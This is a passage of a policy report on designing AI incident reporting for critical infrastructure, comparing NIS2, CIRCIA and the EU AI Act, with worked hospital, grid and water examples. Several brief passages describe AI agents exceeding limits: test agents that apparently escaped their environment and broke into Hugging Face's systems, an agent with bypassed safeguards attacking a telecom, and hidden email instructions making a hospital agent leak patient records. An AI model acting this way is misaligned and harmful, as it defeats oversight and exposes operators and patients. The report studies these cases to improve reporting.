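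Mandatory channels mostly cover serious harm. One analysis estimates that device manufacturers, who are legally required to report, file 90% of the reports in MedWatch, the US medicines regulator's central database. There is also some evidence that a duty to report changes behaviour. A 2023 study by Kesari found that consumer complaints of identity theft fell by 10.1% on average where companies had to report breaches to the state attorney general, possibly because the duty made firms more careful.

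The best-known voluntary channel is the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which has received more than two million reports since 1975. Pilots, controllers and other aviation workers send reports to NASA, which has no power over airlines. NASA removes identifying information, and the aviation regulator, the FAA, generally cannot use the reports to punish anyone. The FAA consulted the industry early in the system's design.

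American railways tried to copy it with the Confidential Close Call Reporting System, which NASA also runs. A trusted, non-regulatory recipient was evidently not enough to attract and keep members, since only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, and some of those left because they thought the system ineffective.

Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would take part as airlines have, because the developers compete fiercely and guard technical information. Some of the FAA's other voluntary schemes also run in partnership with trade unions, which barely exist in the AI industry. Reporting may work better among operators, because many nurses and power engineers already belong to unions or professional bodies that could help run a scheme.

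The review found that regulators usually run the mandatory reporting channels, while bodies without regulatory powers tend to run non-punitive ones designed for learning. Reporters may trust a non-regulator more. A regulator can also have a motive to discourage reports, because many incidents may suggest that it has supervised the industry badly. But regulators can act on the reports they receive, and the review cites evidence that products become safer when the public can report to regulators.

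A system can also benefit from having several kinds of reporter. The full version of Wei and Heim's paper describes a study that estimated that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft were reported to the FAA. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of all reports and added information to another 7% that someone else had filed.

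### CSET's hybrid proposal

CSET's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) proposes two channels in addition to the mandatory one. Organisations and their staff could use one to report other incidents voluntarily, and the other would be a simple channel for the public, journalists and watchdogs. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes a similar division as typical of other fields, where businesses are usually required to report incidents and the public is allowed to.

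The proposal is also "federated", meaning that one central authority would set minimum requirements and each agency would adapt them to its sector. An independent board would investigate the most significant incidents, as the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) does for plane crashes. The NTSB cannot compel anyone to follow its recommendations, but the road safety regulator, NHTSA, can impose standards.

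The case for a mandatory core rests largely on two comparisons. New York's mandatory hospital system recorded 11,028 adverse events between 1998 and 2003, while a national voluntary system collected 176 from the state over a similar period. The voluntary system sought only deaths, permanent harm and severe temporary harm, so the two probably did not count the same events, but a difference of more than sixtyfold is hard to explain by definitions alone.

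The figures for cars are weaker evidence. NHTSA investigated 42 crashes that probably involved driver-assistance systems between 2016 and 2021. After it ordered manufacturers and operators to report such crashes, it recorded 522 in under two years. But investigating a crash is a much bigger step than logging a report, and more of these cars were on the road by then.

The public channel could catch harms that nobody thought to put in the law. NHTSA already uses drivers' complaints to find defects and start recalls. In critical sectors, someone like the patient with the false diabetes diagnosis might use such a channel.

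The main objection is that the three channels may undermine one another. Dixon and Frase want reports to go to an independent outside body to promote transparency and accountability. If that body is the regulator, a hospital has little reason to report an incident when the law does not require it. The evidence from aviation suggests sending voluntary reports to a separate recipient, which the proposal allows but does not require. A public channel also needs staff to separate reports of harm from complaints about poor service.

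### A national-security incident regime

*AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes a much narrower system for the most capable general-purpose models. The system is meant to provide early warning and emergency response, and it has three phases.

Before releasing a model, the provider would write a "national security case", a structured argument, backed by test results, that the model does not pose an unacceptable threat. An incident would be any event that weakens a claim in that case. The provider would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident. The agency would coordinate any emergency response. Afterwards it could investigate, with access to the model and its records, and order all relevant providers to improve their safeguards.

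Ortega illustrates this with a hypothetical attack on a power grid. A provider has claimed that users cannot get round its model's safeguards to carry out cyberattacks. It then discovers that someone has got round them to write convincing fraudulent emails to grid staff. Six hours later, the provider telephones the agency, which warns the grid company before the attack happens. Twenty days after the report, the agency begins tracing how the attacker evaded the safeguards. It then requires providers to test new models against the same technique.

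The most original part is the definition of an incident, which covers precursors to harm, as American nuclear rules do. Ortega cites a plant that had to report in 2024 that a backup containment structure had been out of action for eight hours, although nothing suggested that the reactor was in danger. The definition also gives the provider's staff something specific to check, whereas the OECD's test of whether an event "could plausibly lead" to serious harm might leave them arguing about how a water treatment plant works during an attack.

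But a provider that makes fewer claims will have fewer incidents to report. Ortega acknowledges this and suggests that the agency review each case before release and insist on broad claims, such as that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. This would close the loophole, but deciding whether an event weakens a broad claim takes much the same judgement as the OECD's test. Ortega also does not say how strong the evidence must be.

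The regime would also leave most failures in critical sectors to other rules. For example, a small forecasting model that becomes less accurate over time and leaves a town short of power is not a frontier system, and its failure would not necessarily threaten national security.

### Provider or operator

Cybersecurity laws such as NIS2 and CIRCIA place the reporting duty mainly on the operator, whereas the AI Act, unusually, places it mainly on the provider. Schwab and colleagues found 27 reporting provisions in twenty jurisdictions. Nine of these apply to providers, and only three of the nine, all EU law, are binding and in force. The duties they found in Israel fall on deployers and financial bodies, and those in South Korea fall on financial companies.

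A hypothetical triage tool shows what each approach can miss. Forty hospitals use it to rank emergency patients by urgency, a use that the AI Act classes as high-risk. Each hospital averages two dangerous delays a month. The provider then issues an update that makes the tool underrate infections in older patients, adding an average of one dangerous delay a month at each hospital.

A hospital that sees three delays instead of two will probably blame a busy month. Across all forty hospitals, however, the expected total rises from 80 to 120. If delays occur independently, the usual variation around 80 is about nine (the square root of 80), so a rise of 40 is very unlikely to be chance. Only someone with figures from many hospitals can see the problem. A reporting duty on operators under cybersecurity law might produce no reports, because nobody attacked the tool and it never stopped working.

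Suppose instead that the update is sound, but an intruder uses a stolen password at one hospital to change the tool's settings so that older patients drop down the queue. The hospital can find the strange login in its records. The provider may see nothing wrong, because its software is following its settings. If only the provider had a duty to report, it would report nothing unless the hospital told it about the intrusion.

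| Event | What the hospital can see | What the provider can see | Duty that could miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty update at forty hospitals | A few more delays than usual | The pattern, if hospitals send it their figures | Operator only |
| Intruder changes settings at one hospital | The login and the delayed patients | Possibly nothing | Provider only |

The AI Act partly deals with this by requiring deployers to pass information on. *The Law of Stop* (2026) quotes Article 26(5), under which a deployer that identifies a serious incident must "immediately inform first the provider", and then the importer or distributor and the authority. The high-risk rules that include this duty will apply from December 2027 at the earliest.

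Telling the provider first makes sense when the provider can switch off a faulty update within minutes, but it also lets the company whose product may be at fault start shaping the explanation before the authority hears about the incident. *The Law of Stop* therefore proposes that operators notify the provider and the authority at the same time. This would not slow the repair, and the authority would get an account that the provider had not influenced.

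Requiring both parties to report seems better for critical sectors, provided that each reports what it can know. The hospital would describe what happened to patients and how it kept the service going. The provider would explain the cause and identify other customers at risk. The drawback is that the authority would receive two reports on one event and must be able to match them. An operator that built its own system would file only one report.

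Even this would not catch the faulty update early, because no hospital would yet have an incident to report. Contracts or the law would have to require hospitals to send the provider routine figures on delays. Patients and their families are also unlikely to report problems to a regulator. In a European Commission poll cited in the full version of Wei and Heim's paper, 81% of consumers who had reported a faulty product had told the retailer or service provider, 26% the manufacturer and only 10% a government agency. A hospital is therefore likely to hear complaints first, and needs a way to pass them on.

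### A central AI body or the sector authorities

A government also has to decide whether reports go to one AI body or to the authorities that already supervise each sector. The EU does some of both. National authorities receive most reports on high-risk systems. But the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act, makes certain providers report directly to the European Commission's AI Office, according to Schwab and colleagues. AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, says in its guide *digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* that national authorities still supervise in listed exceptions.

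The choice of recipient affects what happens after a report. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), the Act expressly requires the competent authority to act after a serious incident involving a high-risk system, for example by recalling it from the market. When the incident involves one of the most capable general-purpose models, the Commission can decide whether to take comparable action.

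The best argument for sector authorities is that they can act on reports immediately. A water regulator knows which towns a plant supplies and whether engineers can dose the water by hand, and it may already have the power to order this. It also has a relationship with the company, which Schwab and colleagues found matters a great deal in finance. They sampled five financial documents, none of which creates a statutory duty, but classed 15 of the 21 provisions as enforceable because a bank that ignores its supervisor's guidance can expect questions at their next meeting.

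However, an AI failure that causes no data breach, outage or suspicious payment may not meet any existing channel's test for reporting, no matter how much harm it does. The faulty triage update is an example. *A five-layer framework for AI governance* (2025) argues that cybersecurity and product liability laws may also miss bias and unexpected behaviour, and calls for specific AI reporting duties in telecoms, finance and healthcare.

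Governments can fix this without creating a new reporting channel. Israel's anti-money-laundering authority kept its existing reports but told financial bodies to file one when the use of generative AI or deepfakes raises suspicion. The authority can also retrieve those reports as a group.

The best argument for a central body is that some failures become visible only when someone compares sectors. If the same model misreads medical records in hospitals and damage reports at insurers, two regulators may each receive a few puzzling reports and treat them as local errors. Schwab and colleagues found no instrument in any of the twenty jurisdictions that creates a body to combine information across sectors. Shaffer Shane argues in *AI incident reporting* that Britain lacks a central overview of incidents and that the technology ministry should build one, because sector regulators will collect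 some reports but are likely to miss new kinds of harm from the most advanced AI.

Separate channels also tend to produce records that nobody can combine. Dixon and Frase show this in American healthcare, where states adapted the same national list of serious events in different ways. In cybersecurity, Wei and Heim count at least 45 reporting requirements across 22 federal agencies, some of them duplicates.

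A central body would know less about each service, though, and would usually lack the authority to order a hospital or power company to act. If every report went there first, an urgent report could be delayed while staff worked out which regulator to call.

For critical sectors, the sector authority or CSIRT should therefore normally receive the report first and deal with the emergency, while a central body automatically gets a copy and looks for patterns, so the operator need not file twice. The full version of Wei and Heim's paper describes how the US Coast Guard's National Response Center already takes many kinds of reports through a single contact point and forwards them, sending railway accidents to the rail regulator and pollution to the environmental regulator. An AI contact point could do the same for failures that affect several sectors or have no obvious regulator.

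Automatic forwarding suits mandatory reports, which the regulator is entitled to see anyway. Voluntary reports need a separate route, because if the night-shift technician's account of the muted alarm reached the water regulator with a name attached, other technicians would soon stop reporting. The central body could receive voluntary reports directly, remove the names and pass on only the lessons. This would work only if the body had no power to issue fines and the law protected the people who reported to it.

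## Deciding which AI events must be reported

After deciding who reports and to whom, a government needs a test of which events to report that staff can apply while they are still trying to restore a service. Most laws combine a definition of the kinds of event that count with a reporting threshold that excludes those too small to matter. An AI event can fail to meet either the definition or the threshold. Forecasts that gradually become less accurate may not meet the definition of a cyber incident, no matter how much harm they cause. The theft of a model clearly meets the definition but may fall below the threshold because it disrupts nothing.

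### NIS2's "significant incident"

NIS2 defines an incident as an event "compromising the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality" of data, or of services that computer systems offer. A system loses availability when people cannot use it, integrity when something has improperly changed its data, and confidentiality when unauthorized people can read its data. Authenticity means that data come from their apparent source. The definition does not require an attacker, so a faulty update that takes a control room's software offline is an incident.

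Under Article 23(3), an incident is significant if it "has caused or is capable of causing severe operational disruption of the services" or financial loss for the operator. It is also significant if it has affected or could affect other people or organisations "by causing considerable material or non-material damage".

The words "capable of causing" greatly widen the duty to report. If an intruder can change the settings of a hospital's triage tool, the hospital may have to report before the intruder changes anything. The rest of the wording is loose, and the directive gives no figures for "severe" or "considerable". "Severe" presumably applies to financial loss too, but read literally, the wording covers a loss of any size, even €100.

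In 2024 the European Commission set thresholds for when an incident counts as significant at cloud providers, data centres and several other kinds of digital business. An incident is significant if it causes a direct loss above €500,000 or 5% of annual turnover, whichever is lower, or if a cloud service is completely down for more than 30 minutes. If at least two incidents within six months have the same apparent cause, the business adds their losses together. A similar rule would suit AI in other sectors, because a faulty model often causes harm through many small errors. Power companies, waterworks and hospitals have no such EU-wide thresholds and depend on whatever their national authorities set.

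### CIRCIA's "substantial cyber incident"

CISA has not yet published its final rule, so the 2024 proposal is the only public wording. It defines a cyber incident as an occurrence that "actually jeopardizes" information or an information system "without lawful authority". The first phrase excludes failed attacks, and the second excludes an AI malfunction with no intruder, because nobody has acted without permission.

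A cyber incident is substantial if it leads to any of four results:

- a "substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability" of the organisation's system or network;
- a "serious impact on the safety and resiliency" of its operational systems and processes;
- a disruption of its ability to do business or deliver goods or services;
- unauthorised access to its systems or nonpublic information through a compromised cloud or other hosting provider, or through a supply chain compromise.

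Only the first two include a word for severity. CISA's commentary on the proposal narrows the others somewhat by listing events that probably would not qualify, such as the brief outage of a public website with no critical function, or malware that antivirus software stops before it runs. But a company's lawyers will base their advice on the text of the rule, under which a ten-minute interruption to online billing could count as a disruption.

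Unauthorized access through a supplier can be reportable even if it disrupts nothing, presumably because the SolarWinds intruders came to spy rather than to disrupt systems. Oddly, this means a power company may have to report if someone breaks into a vendor's hosted model and uses it to read one of the company's confidential files, but if someone steals the same file directly from the company, it must first decide whether the loss was substantial.

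### The AI Act's "serious and irreversible disruption"

Under Article 3(49) of the AI Act, an AI system's "incident or malfunctioning" is serious if it leads, even indirectly, to one of four harms. The harm written for critical sectors is a disruption to the running of critical infrastructure that is both "serious and irreversible". The other three are death or serious harm to a person's health, infringement of EU law intended to protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment.

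The EU AI Act's test includes "malfunctioning", so it covers an AI system that simply makes errors. CIRCIA excludes such errors, and NIS2 may or may not cover them. In other respects, the AI Act's test is the narrowest of the three. The harm must already have happened, and a disruption must be both serious and irreversible, whereas NIS2 requires only that it be severe. The duty to report also applies only to high-risk systems, which for infrastructure means safety components in digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

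The 2026 amendments by the European Parliament and Council clarified that a system used solely to improve efficiency or performance is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A model that forecasts demand so that a grid company can buy cheaper power therefore probably falls outside the Act, but it might be covered if the control room relied on its forecasts to prevent blackouts.

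### What the Commission means by serious, irreversible and indirect

The Act required the Commission to explain the reporting duty by August 2025. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the Commission opened a consultation on a draft that September and had not published a final version as of summer 2026. It doesn't appear to have published one by early December either, so the interpretations below could change.

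The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* gives three examples of a serious disruption: an imminent threat to life or physical safety, including through serious harm to basic supplies; the destruction of key infrastructure; and "disruption in social and economic activities". The last is broad enough to cover almost any outage, so whether an outage must be reported depends mostly on whether the disruption is irreversible.

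The draft treats a disruption as irreversible mainly when something physical or informational is gone for good, or nearly so. Its examples include:

- damage that requires rebuilding, or destroys specialised equipment that is not readily available;
- contamination of water, soil or air;
- the loss of essential records, such as patient data, that nobody can reliably reconstruct;
- the permanent loss of a rail junction, substation or similar node that would take years to replace.

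This makes damage to equipment matter more than how long people go without service. Suppose an AI safety component fails to prevent a substation from burning out, but engineers reroute the supply within an hour. The provider may still have to report the incident if the substation will take three years to replace. If the component instead cuts off a region's power for two days without damaging anything, the disruption is reversible, even though it affects far more people.

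Such a blackout could still be reportable because of the harm it does to people or property. The European Commission counts an injury or illness as serious if it puts someone in hospital or prolongs a stay there. A patient whose ventilator failed at home might meet that test. Damaged equipment can count as serious harm to property if it can no longer serve its purpose and the damage exceeds 5% of its purchase price. For a €2 million transformer, that means damage of more than €100,000.

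The draft applies a familiar legal test for causation, under which an AI system caused a harm if the harm "in its concrete form" would not have occurred without the system's failure. A probable link is enough, and the link can be indirect. For example, a system might wrongly rate a patient as low-risk, leading the doctor to miss a condition that would otherwise have been easy to spot, or a credit-scoring system might wrongly mark someone as unreliable, leading the lender to refuse a loan.

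A power grid example shows how this works when several things go wrong. An operator schedules enough plants to meet forecast demand plus a reserve of 600 megawatts (MW). Demand will reach 10,000 MW, but a drifting model forecasts only 9,600 MW, so the operator schedules 10,200 MW. A 500 MW plant then fails, which leaves 9,700 MW and a shortage of 300 MW. With a correct forecast, the operator would have had 10,100 MW after the same failure, and nobody would have lost power. The forecast error and the plant failure therefore both caused the power cuts.

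If the failed plant had supplied 800 MW, the shortage would have been 200 MW with a correct forecast and 600 MW with the wrong one. The words "in its concrete form" suggest that the model still counts as a cause, because its error made the actual cuts three times as large. A provider might argue otherwise, and the draft does not settle the point.

The draft also counts harm as caused by an AI system only if the system was used as intended or misused in a reasonably foreseeable way, and it excludes harm due to users' unexpected errors. Providers could use this limit to blame their customers. A doctor who trusts a wrong scan result is making a foreseeable mistake, and the draft's examples treat harm from such mistakes as reportable. Whether harm should be reportable is less clear when a hospital uses a triage tool on children although the provider tested it only on adults. An authority would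 probably want to know about that case regardless of who was at fault.

A bigger problem is that one passage in the draft could mean the infrastructure test almost never applies. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 73*, providers of systems for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III report only breaches of fundamental rights if other EU laws already impose equivalent reporting duties on them. The draft notes that NIS2 and the CER Directive cover energy, water and the other listed infrastructure, and concludes that providers of AI for those sectors need to report only such breaches. Its examples of reportable breaches are a load-shedding system that cuts power mainly in poor areas and a maintenance system that delays pipe repairs in certain ethnic neighbourhoods.

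But NIS2 and the CER Directive place their duties on operators, and the provider of an AI system is often a software company that neither law covers. If its product destroyed a substation, the draft would excuse the provider from reporting even though it had no other duty to report. The grid operator would report the loss, perhaps without knowing the cause. Elsewhere, the draft explains when a provider should report an irreversible disruption after learning that its customer has filed a NIS2 report. That explanation makes little sense if the exemption is this wide. The wording of Article 73 supports a narrower exemption, limited to providers that have an equivalent duty themselves.

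### When the Article 73 duty begins

Article 73 of the AI Act does not yet require anyone to report incidents involving high-risk systems, although its formal start date has passed. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that the parts of the Act that were neither in force nor postponed began to apply on 2 August 2026. These included Article 73. But the amendments delayed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, and without those rules the reporting duty has nothing to apply to. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, accordingly gives the later dates for reporting too.

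| AI system | Duty begins | What the provider reports |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as grid safety components and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 | All four harms, or only breaches of fundamental rights if the provider has an equivalent duty |
| Products under the safety laws in Annex I, Section A, such as lifts | 2 August 2028 | All four harms |
| Medical devices | 2 August 2028 | Breaches of fundamental rights only |
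| Products under the safety laws in Annex I, Section B, such as vehicles, aircraft and machinery | Never | Whatever the product's own safety law requires |

The amendments moved machinery to the last row. The reporting duty for medical devices is narrow because their manufacturers already report serious incidents under the EU's medical device rules.

Systems already on the market when the high-risk rules start to apply are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. This exemption matters in critical sectors, where equipment lasts for decades. A private grid company that installs an AI safety component in 2026 and never redesigns it could run it until 2045 without its provider ever having to report a serious incident. A government that wants to know about such failures will need to require reporting in its energy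 or water law.

### The same events under three tests

The table applies the three tests to five events. It assumes that NIS2 or CIRCIA covers the operator and that the AI Act's high-risk rules have started to apply.

| Event | NIS2 | CIRCIA (2024 proposal) | AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| A power company finds that someone has altered its training data, before it trains the model | Possibly, if the event was "capable of" causing severe disruption | Probably not, unless the intruder came through a supplier | No, because no harm resulted |
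| Hidden instructions in an email make a hospital's office agent send out patient records | Yes, if the damage to patients is considerable | Yes, if the loss of confidentiality is substantial | Probably not, because an office agent is rarely high-risk |
| Drifting forecasts lead to an evening of local power cuts, with no attacker | Debatable, because the software ran as designed | No, because nobody acted without authority | Not as a disruption, because it is reversible |
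| A faulty AI safety component blacks out a region for two days | Yes | No, unless an intruder caused the fault | Not as a disruption, but possibly for deaths or injuries |
| An attacker's AI agent breaks into a telecom company's conventional network | Yes, if severe disruption or considerable damage could follow | Yes, if any of the four results follows | No, because no high-risk system failed |

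The tests give different results for the altered training data because each treats potential harm differently. Under NIS2, the answer depends on whether "capable" refers to the data before the company found them, when they could have caused blackouts if nobody had checked them, or afterwards, when they are harmless. The first reading seems better because an intruder who altered the data may have altered something else. Under CIRCIA, the closest comparison is CISA's example of malware that antivirus software catches in time, which would probably not be reportable.

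The disclosure of the hospital's records probably happened "without lawful authority" under CIRCIA, because the hospital never authorised its agent to send them to a stranger. A lawyer could argue otherwise, since nobody stole a password and the agent had permission to read the records, but that argument is weak. Data protection law may require a separate report.

No test clearly covers the drifting forecasts, even though they left people without power. The hardest question under NIS2 is whether electricity is a service that computer systems "offer". If it isn't, the company would have to show that the forecasts had lost integrity, although nobody had altered them and the model had processed its data correctly. The outage may still be reportable under the CER Directive, because operators named under it must report significant disruptions to essential services whatever the cause. The energy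 authority would then learn of the outage, but not necessarily that an AI model caused it.

On 28 April 2025, almost all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power, and grid operators had restored the transmission network by early the next morning. Investigators did not blame AI. Even if a faulty AI safety component had caused the blackout, the disruption alone would apparently not have met the draft's test, which requires disruption to be "irreversible". The provider would still have had to report the incident because of deaths or injuries, unless the draft's exemption for infrastructure also covered them.

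The last event resembles an attack that *Infosecurity Magazine* reported on 9 November 2026, in which an AI agent whose safeguards had been bypassed attacked a European telecom company for two weeks. Cybersecurity laws can cover such an attack whatever tools the attacker uses, though the company may never mention AI in its report. Rules on model developers might separately require the developer of the agent's underlying model to report the attack.

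### Whether cybersecurity definitions cover attacks on models

Many attacks on AI already count as breaches of confidentiality, integrity or availability, so a government may not need a new definition for them. A trained model is a file of numbers, so stealing it breaches confidentiality and tampering with it breaches integrity. Altering the training data breaches the integrity of that data, and flooding a model with requests until it stops responding makes it unavailable. Bieringer and colleagues' definition of an AI security incident uses the same three terms.

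Keeping the existing terms is practical because security staff and CSIRTs already know them. A separate definition of an AI attack would force an operator to decide, during an emergency, whether a break-in that reached both an ordinary database and a model was one kind of event or two.

The difficult cases are attacks in which the software works as designed. A fraudster can adjust payments until a bank's model scores them as legitimate, without altering the model or any stored data, and send them through the normal channel. Someone can also make an unauthorised copy of a model's abilities by asking it many ordinary questions and training another model on the answers, even though the developer authorised each answer. In its 2025 classification of attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST used categories close to the traditional three, but added misuse for attacks that bypass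 the restrictions on a generative model's output.

NIS2 probably covers the fraudster's case. Its definition of an incident includes the data a system is processing and the services it offers, and a manipulated fraud score is arguably processed data that has lost its integrity. CIRCIA is harder to apply, because the bank allowed the fraudster to submit payments and the fraudster didn't break into anything. Even under NIS2, a lawyer might need several hours to work through the argument. The person deciding whether to escalate the event is more likely to be a security analyst on a night shift, who checks for stolen passwords and altered files and doesn't escalate the event because there are none.

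Legislators could fix this by keeping the existing definition and adding that integrity includes the reliability of an AI system's output when someone has deliberately manipulated its inputs, training data, instructions or settings. Malfunctions need a separate provision. A model that is wrong because the weather has changed has not lost integrity as security analysts use the term, and extending the term to cover such errors would make every inaccurate forecast a cyber incident.

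### Near misses

A threshold based on harm produces reports only after someone has been harmed, and serious harm may be so rare that a dangerous fault goes unnoticed for months. Suppose 40 hospitals use a prescription-checking tool that misses a total of 40 dangerous drug combinations a year. Pharmacists catch 38 of them, and the other two each seriously harm a patient.

If the hospitals report only the errors that cause harm, the authority can expect 0.5 reports in the first three months. Assuming the errors occur independently, the chance that it receives none is *e*^(−0.5), or about 61%. If the hospitals also report one in five near misses, the expected number rises to 2.4 and the chance of receiving none falls to *e*^(−2.4), or about 9%.

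The near misses would also show that pharmacists prevent 95% of the harm. A hospital that saw only the two injuries might think the tool was reliable enough to cut back on pharmacists' checks, when those checks were the reason so few patients were injured.

In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) argue that a model developer's legal duty to report an event should depend on how much the government and the public would learn from it about risk. They argue that unexpected behaviour and failed safeguards can be very informative even when nobody is hurt. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It is unclear whether state laws such as California's and New York's required OpenAI to report this, because their definitions mostly require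 physical injury or worse.

They also object to thresholds that depend on facts only an investigation could establish. The same objection applies to the word "irreversible" in the AI Act. Two days after a failure, when a report on infrastructure is due, engineers may not know whether they can repair a damaged transformer. The European Commission's draft tells providers to send an initial report if they are unsure. This is sensible, but a provider hoping for a quick repair may convince itself that the damage is reversible and not send one.

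Reporting near misses has substantial drawbacks, and the most obvious is the number of reports. AI systems make mistakes constantly, and staff correct most of them as part of their normal work. If every corrected summary or rejected forecast counted as a near miss, a large hospital could file hundreds of reports a week, and the authority would struggle to find the few that mattered.

A duty to report can also discourage people from looking for faults. An operator that tests its model carefully will find more near misses than one that doesn't, and so will have more to report. Arnold and Llerena warn that a company has a reason to assess less when its duty to report depends on a risk assessment with no minimum requirements. An authority also cannot treat a high number of reported near misses as a sign of poor safety, since the hospital with the most reports may have the most attentive pharmacists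 rather than the most dangerous tool.

Finally, a leaked description of an attack that nearly worked could help the next attacker. A collection of such descriptions from every power company in a country would be an attractive target.

NIS2 requires operators to report significant incidents and lets them choose whether to report lesser incidents, threats and near misses. CSIRTs and authorities can deal with the mandatory reports first, and a voluntary report creates no new obligations for the operator. DORA similarly lets financial firms report significant cyber threats voluntarily. Separating mandatory from voluntary reports keeps authorities from being overwhelmed while giving careful operators a way to send warnings.

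Voluntary reporting probably won't produce many warnings, given how few events New York's hospitals sent to the voluntary national scheme. Legislators could get more by requiring reports of a small class of near misses, defined by something staff can observe. For example, they could require a report whenever a person had to override or switch off an AI safety component to prevent injury or the loss of a service. Staff would not have to estimate how likely the harm had been or report routine corrections to summaries.

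EU product law already contains a duty of this kind. Since 11 September 2026, the rules described in the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* have required manufacturers of software and connected devices to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents. Attackers' use of a vulnerability is enough to trigger a report, even without evidence of serious harm.

For more common near misses, totals may be enough. Arnold and Llerena suggest that companies report periodically and be allowed to combine and anonymise events. A hospital could send a quarterly count of the drug combinations that its tool missed and its pharmacists caught. That would take far less time than reporting each one, and a sudden rise across several hospitals would still point to a faulty update.

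### Drafting a threshold

A water regulator that wants to know when AI contributes to a serious failure should start with the harm, in this case people going without safe water. If it started with a list of AI technologies or types of attack, the list would soon be out of date, and the regulator would still have to decide which events mattered.

Next, it needs a measure that engineers can calculate on the day. One option is household-hours, the number of households affected multiplied by the hours they go without safe water:

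*households* × *hours* ≥ 10,000.

A threshold of 10,000 household-hours would cover a failure that affects 5,000 households for two hours or 400 households for 25 hours. But a failure that affects 100 households would not be reportable until it had lasted more than four days. The regulator might therefore add a second trigger, such as 50 households without safe water for 24 hours. It should also require a report when an AI system contributed to the failure or when staff cannot yet rule that out. Otherwise a utility could delay its report for months while it investigates.

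The regulator should then test the draft on real and invented cases, including some that should not be reportable. Suppose a poor demand forecast makes a utility run its pumps when electricity is expensive. The draft correctly leaves this event out, because the utility loses money but nobody loses water. Now suppose an intruder feeds false readings to an AI dosing system, and an engineer overrides it before any unsafe water leaves the plant. The household-hours test would miss this event, but a mandatory category for overrides would catch it.

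The Monterrey attack would also go unreported under the household-hours test, because no household lost water. It would be more useful to require reports only of attempts on a control system that come from inside the utility's own network, since an intruder must already have broken in to make one. Requiring reports of every attempt would go too far, because automated programs try passwords on internet-connected computers all day.

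The last step is to estimate how many reports the rule will produce. Suppose each of the 300 utilities has 12 noticeable AI failures a year, or 3,600 in total. If 2% exceed the threshold and utilities report 60% of those, the regulator will receive about 43 reports a year. At two working days per report, one person could handle them in less than half a year.

The regulator could also copy NIS2 and include failures "capable of causing" the same harm. If a quarter of all failures met that test, the total would rise to 540 reports, which would occupy about five people full time. The regulator could hire the staff, raise the threshold, or keep the threshold and ask for only a few lines on each event that caused no harm.

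These figures are invented, and a regulator will seldom have good ones at the start. Even CISA, which had years of voluntary reports, had to rely on broad assumptions when it estimated that its 2024 proposal would produce about 210,000 reports over eleven years and cost industry and government $2.6 billion. A regulator can improve on guesswork cheaply by asking ten utilities of different sizes to log every AI failure for three months before the threshold becomes final. The law should also let the regulator revise the threshold later without going back to the legislature, because the ways utilities use AI, and the ways it fails, will change.

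## What information a report should contain

When an event passes the threshold, someone has to fill in a report, often while colleagues are still trying to restore the service. The form they use largely determines what others can learn from the event. Suppose three of the forty hospitals with the faulty triage update notice a problem and report it. One writes only "AI triage error", another names the product but not the version, and the third blames a new nurse. The authority can't tell from these reports that all three hospitals have the same fault.

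### The general templates

In January 2025, CSET proposed a list of what incident reports should contain in *AI Incidents: Key Components for a Mandatory Reporting Regime*. The OECD published a framework of 29 reporting criteria the following month. The European Commission has drafted a form for serious incidents involving high-risk systems, separate from its template for general-purpose models. Sidhu and colleagues compare these three approaches and offer their own template. They cite the general-purpose template as the source of the Commission's fields, but some of those fields, such as an EU database number and a serial number, fit the high-risk form.

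| | OECD | CSET | Commission's draft | Sidhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System identity | How the operator used the system, its autonomy, whether several systems interacted | Technical documents such as model cards and datasheets | EU database number, serial or batch number, software and firmware versions | Name and version of each model involved |
| Cause | Direct cause or contributing factor, then detailed categories | Detailed categories from the start | Likely cause first, root cause in the final report | Suspected factors, with "unknown" as an option |
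| Impact | Types and amount of harm | The same, plus how often it occurs, whether anyone can remedy it and whether people could avoid the system | Types and amount of harm | Types of harm, people affected, economic damage |
| Who was harmed | Groups such as children, businesses and trade unions | Affected people and organisations | Users | Users and non-users, counted separately |

The Commission's approach to identity suits a product such as a lift, because the authority can use a serial number to identify exactly which units to recall. It works less well for software that runs in a supplier's cloud and changes every few weeks. An investigator would learn much more from CSET's documents. A model card, for example, is a developer's short description of a model's purpose, training and limits. But a hospital rarely has these documents, and the provider could send them once instead of with every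 report.

In critical sectors, it matters a great deal whether a report counts only an AI system's users or everyone its errors affect. Nurses use a triage tool and engineers use a grid forecast, but patients and households bear the consequences when these are wrong. A form that counts only users could record a fatal triage error as affecting one nurse and omit the patient who died.

Sidhu and colleagues' template avoids that problem but has other gaps for an operator of an essential service. Its list of harms has no entry for loss of service, so a blackout goes under "other". Its list of intended uses has no entry for demand forecasting, which also goes under "other". The template has no field for the system's provider or the model's developer.

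A form for critical sectors needs both the day the harm stopped and the day someone fixed the system, because an operator may restore the service by hand weeks before anyone repairs the model. The Commission's form has fields for the start, end and detection of an incident, but Sidhu and colleagues point out that the end could be either day. Their own template uses the day the system returned to normal.

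### From the OECD's criteria to technical standards

Standards bodies are turning the OECD's criteria into common formats. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Incident Reporting; Part 2* (2026), from the European telecoms standards institute, defines a machine-readable record with 30 fields. The eight mandatory fields are the version of the format, a title, a description, the AI system's relationship to the incident, the submitter's details, a link to supporting material, the severity and the type of harm.

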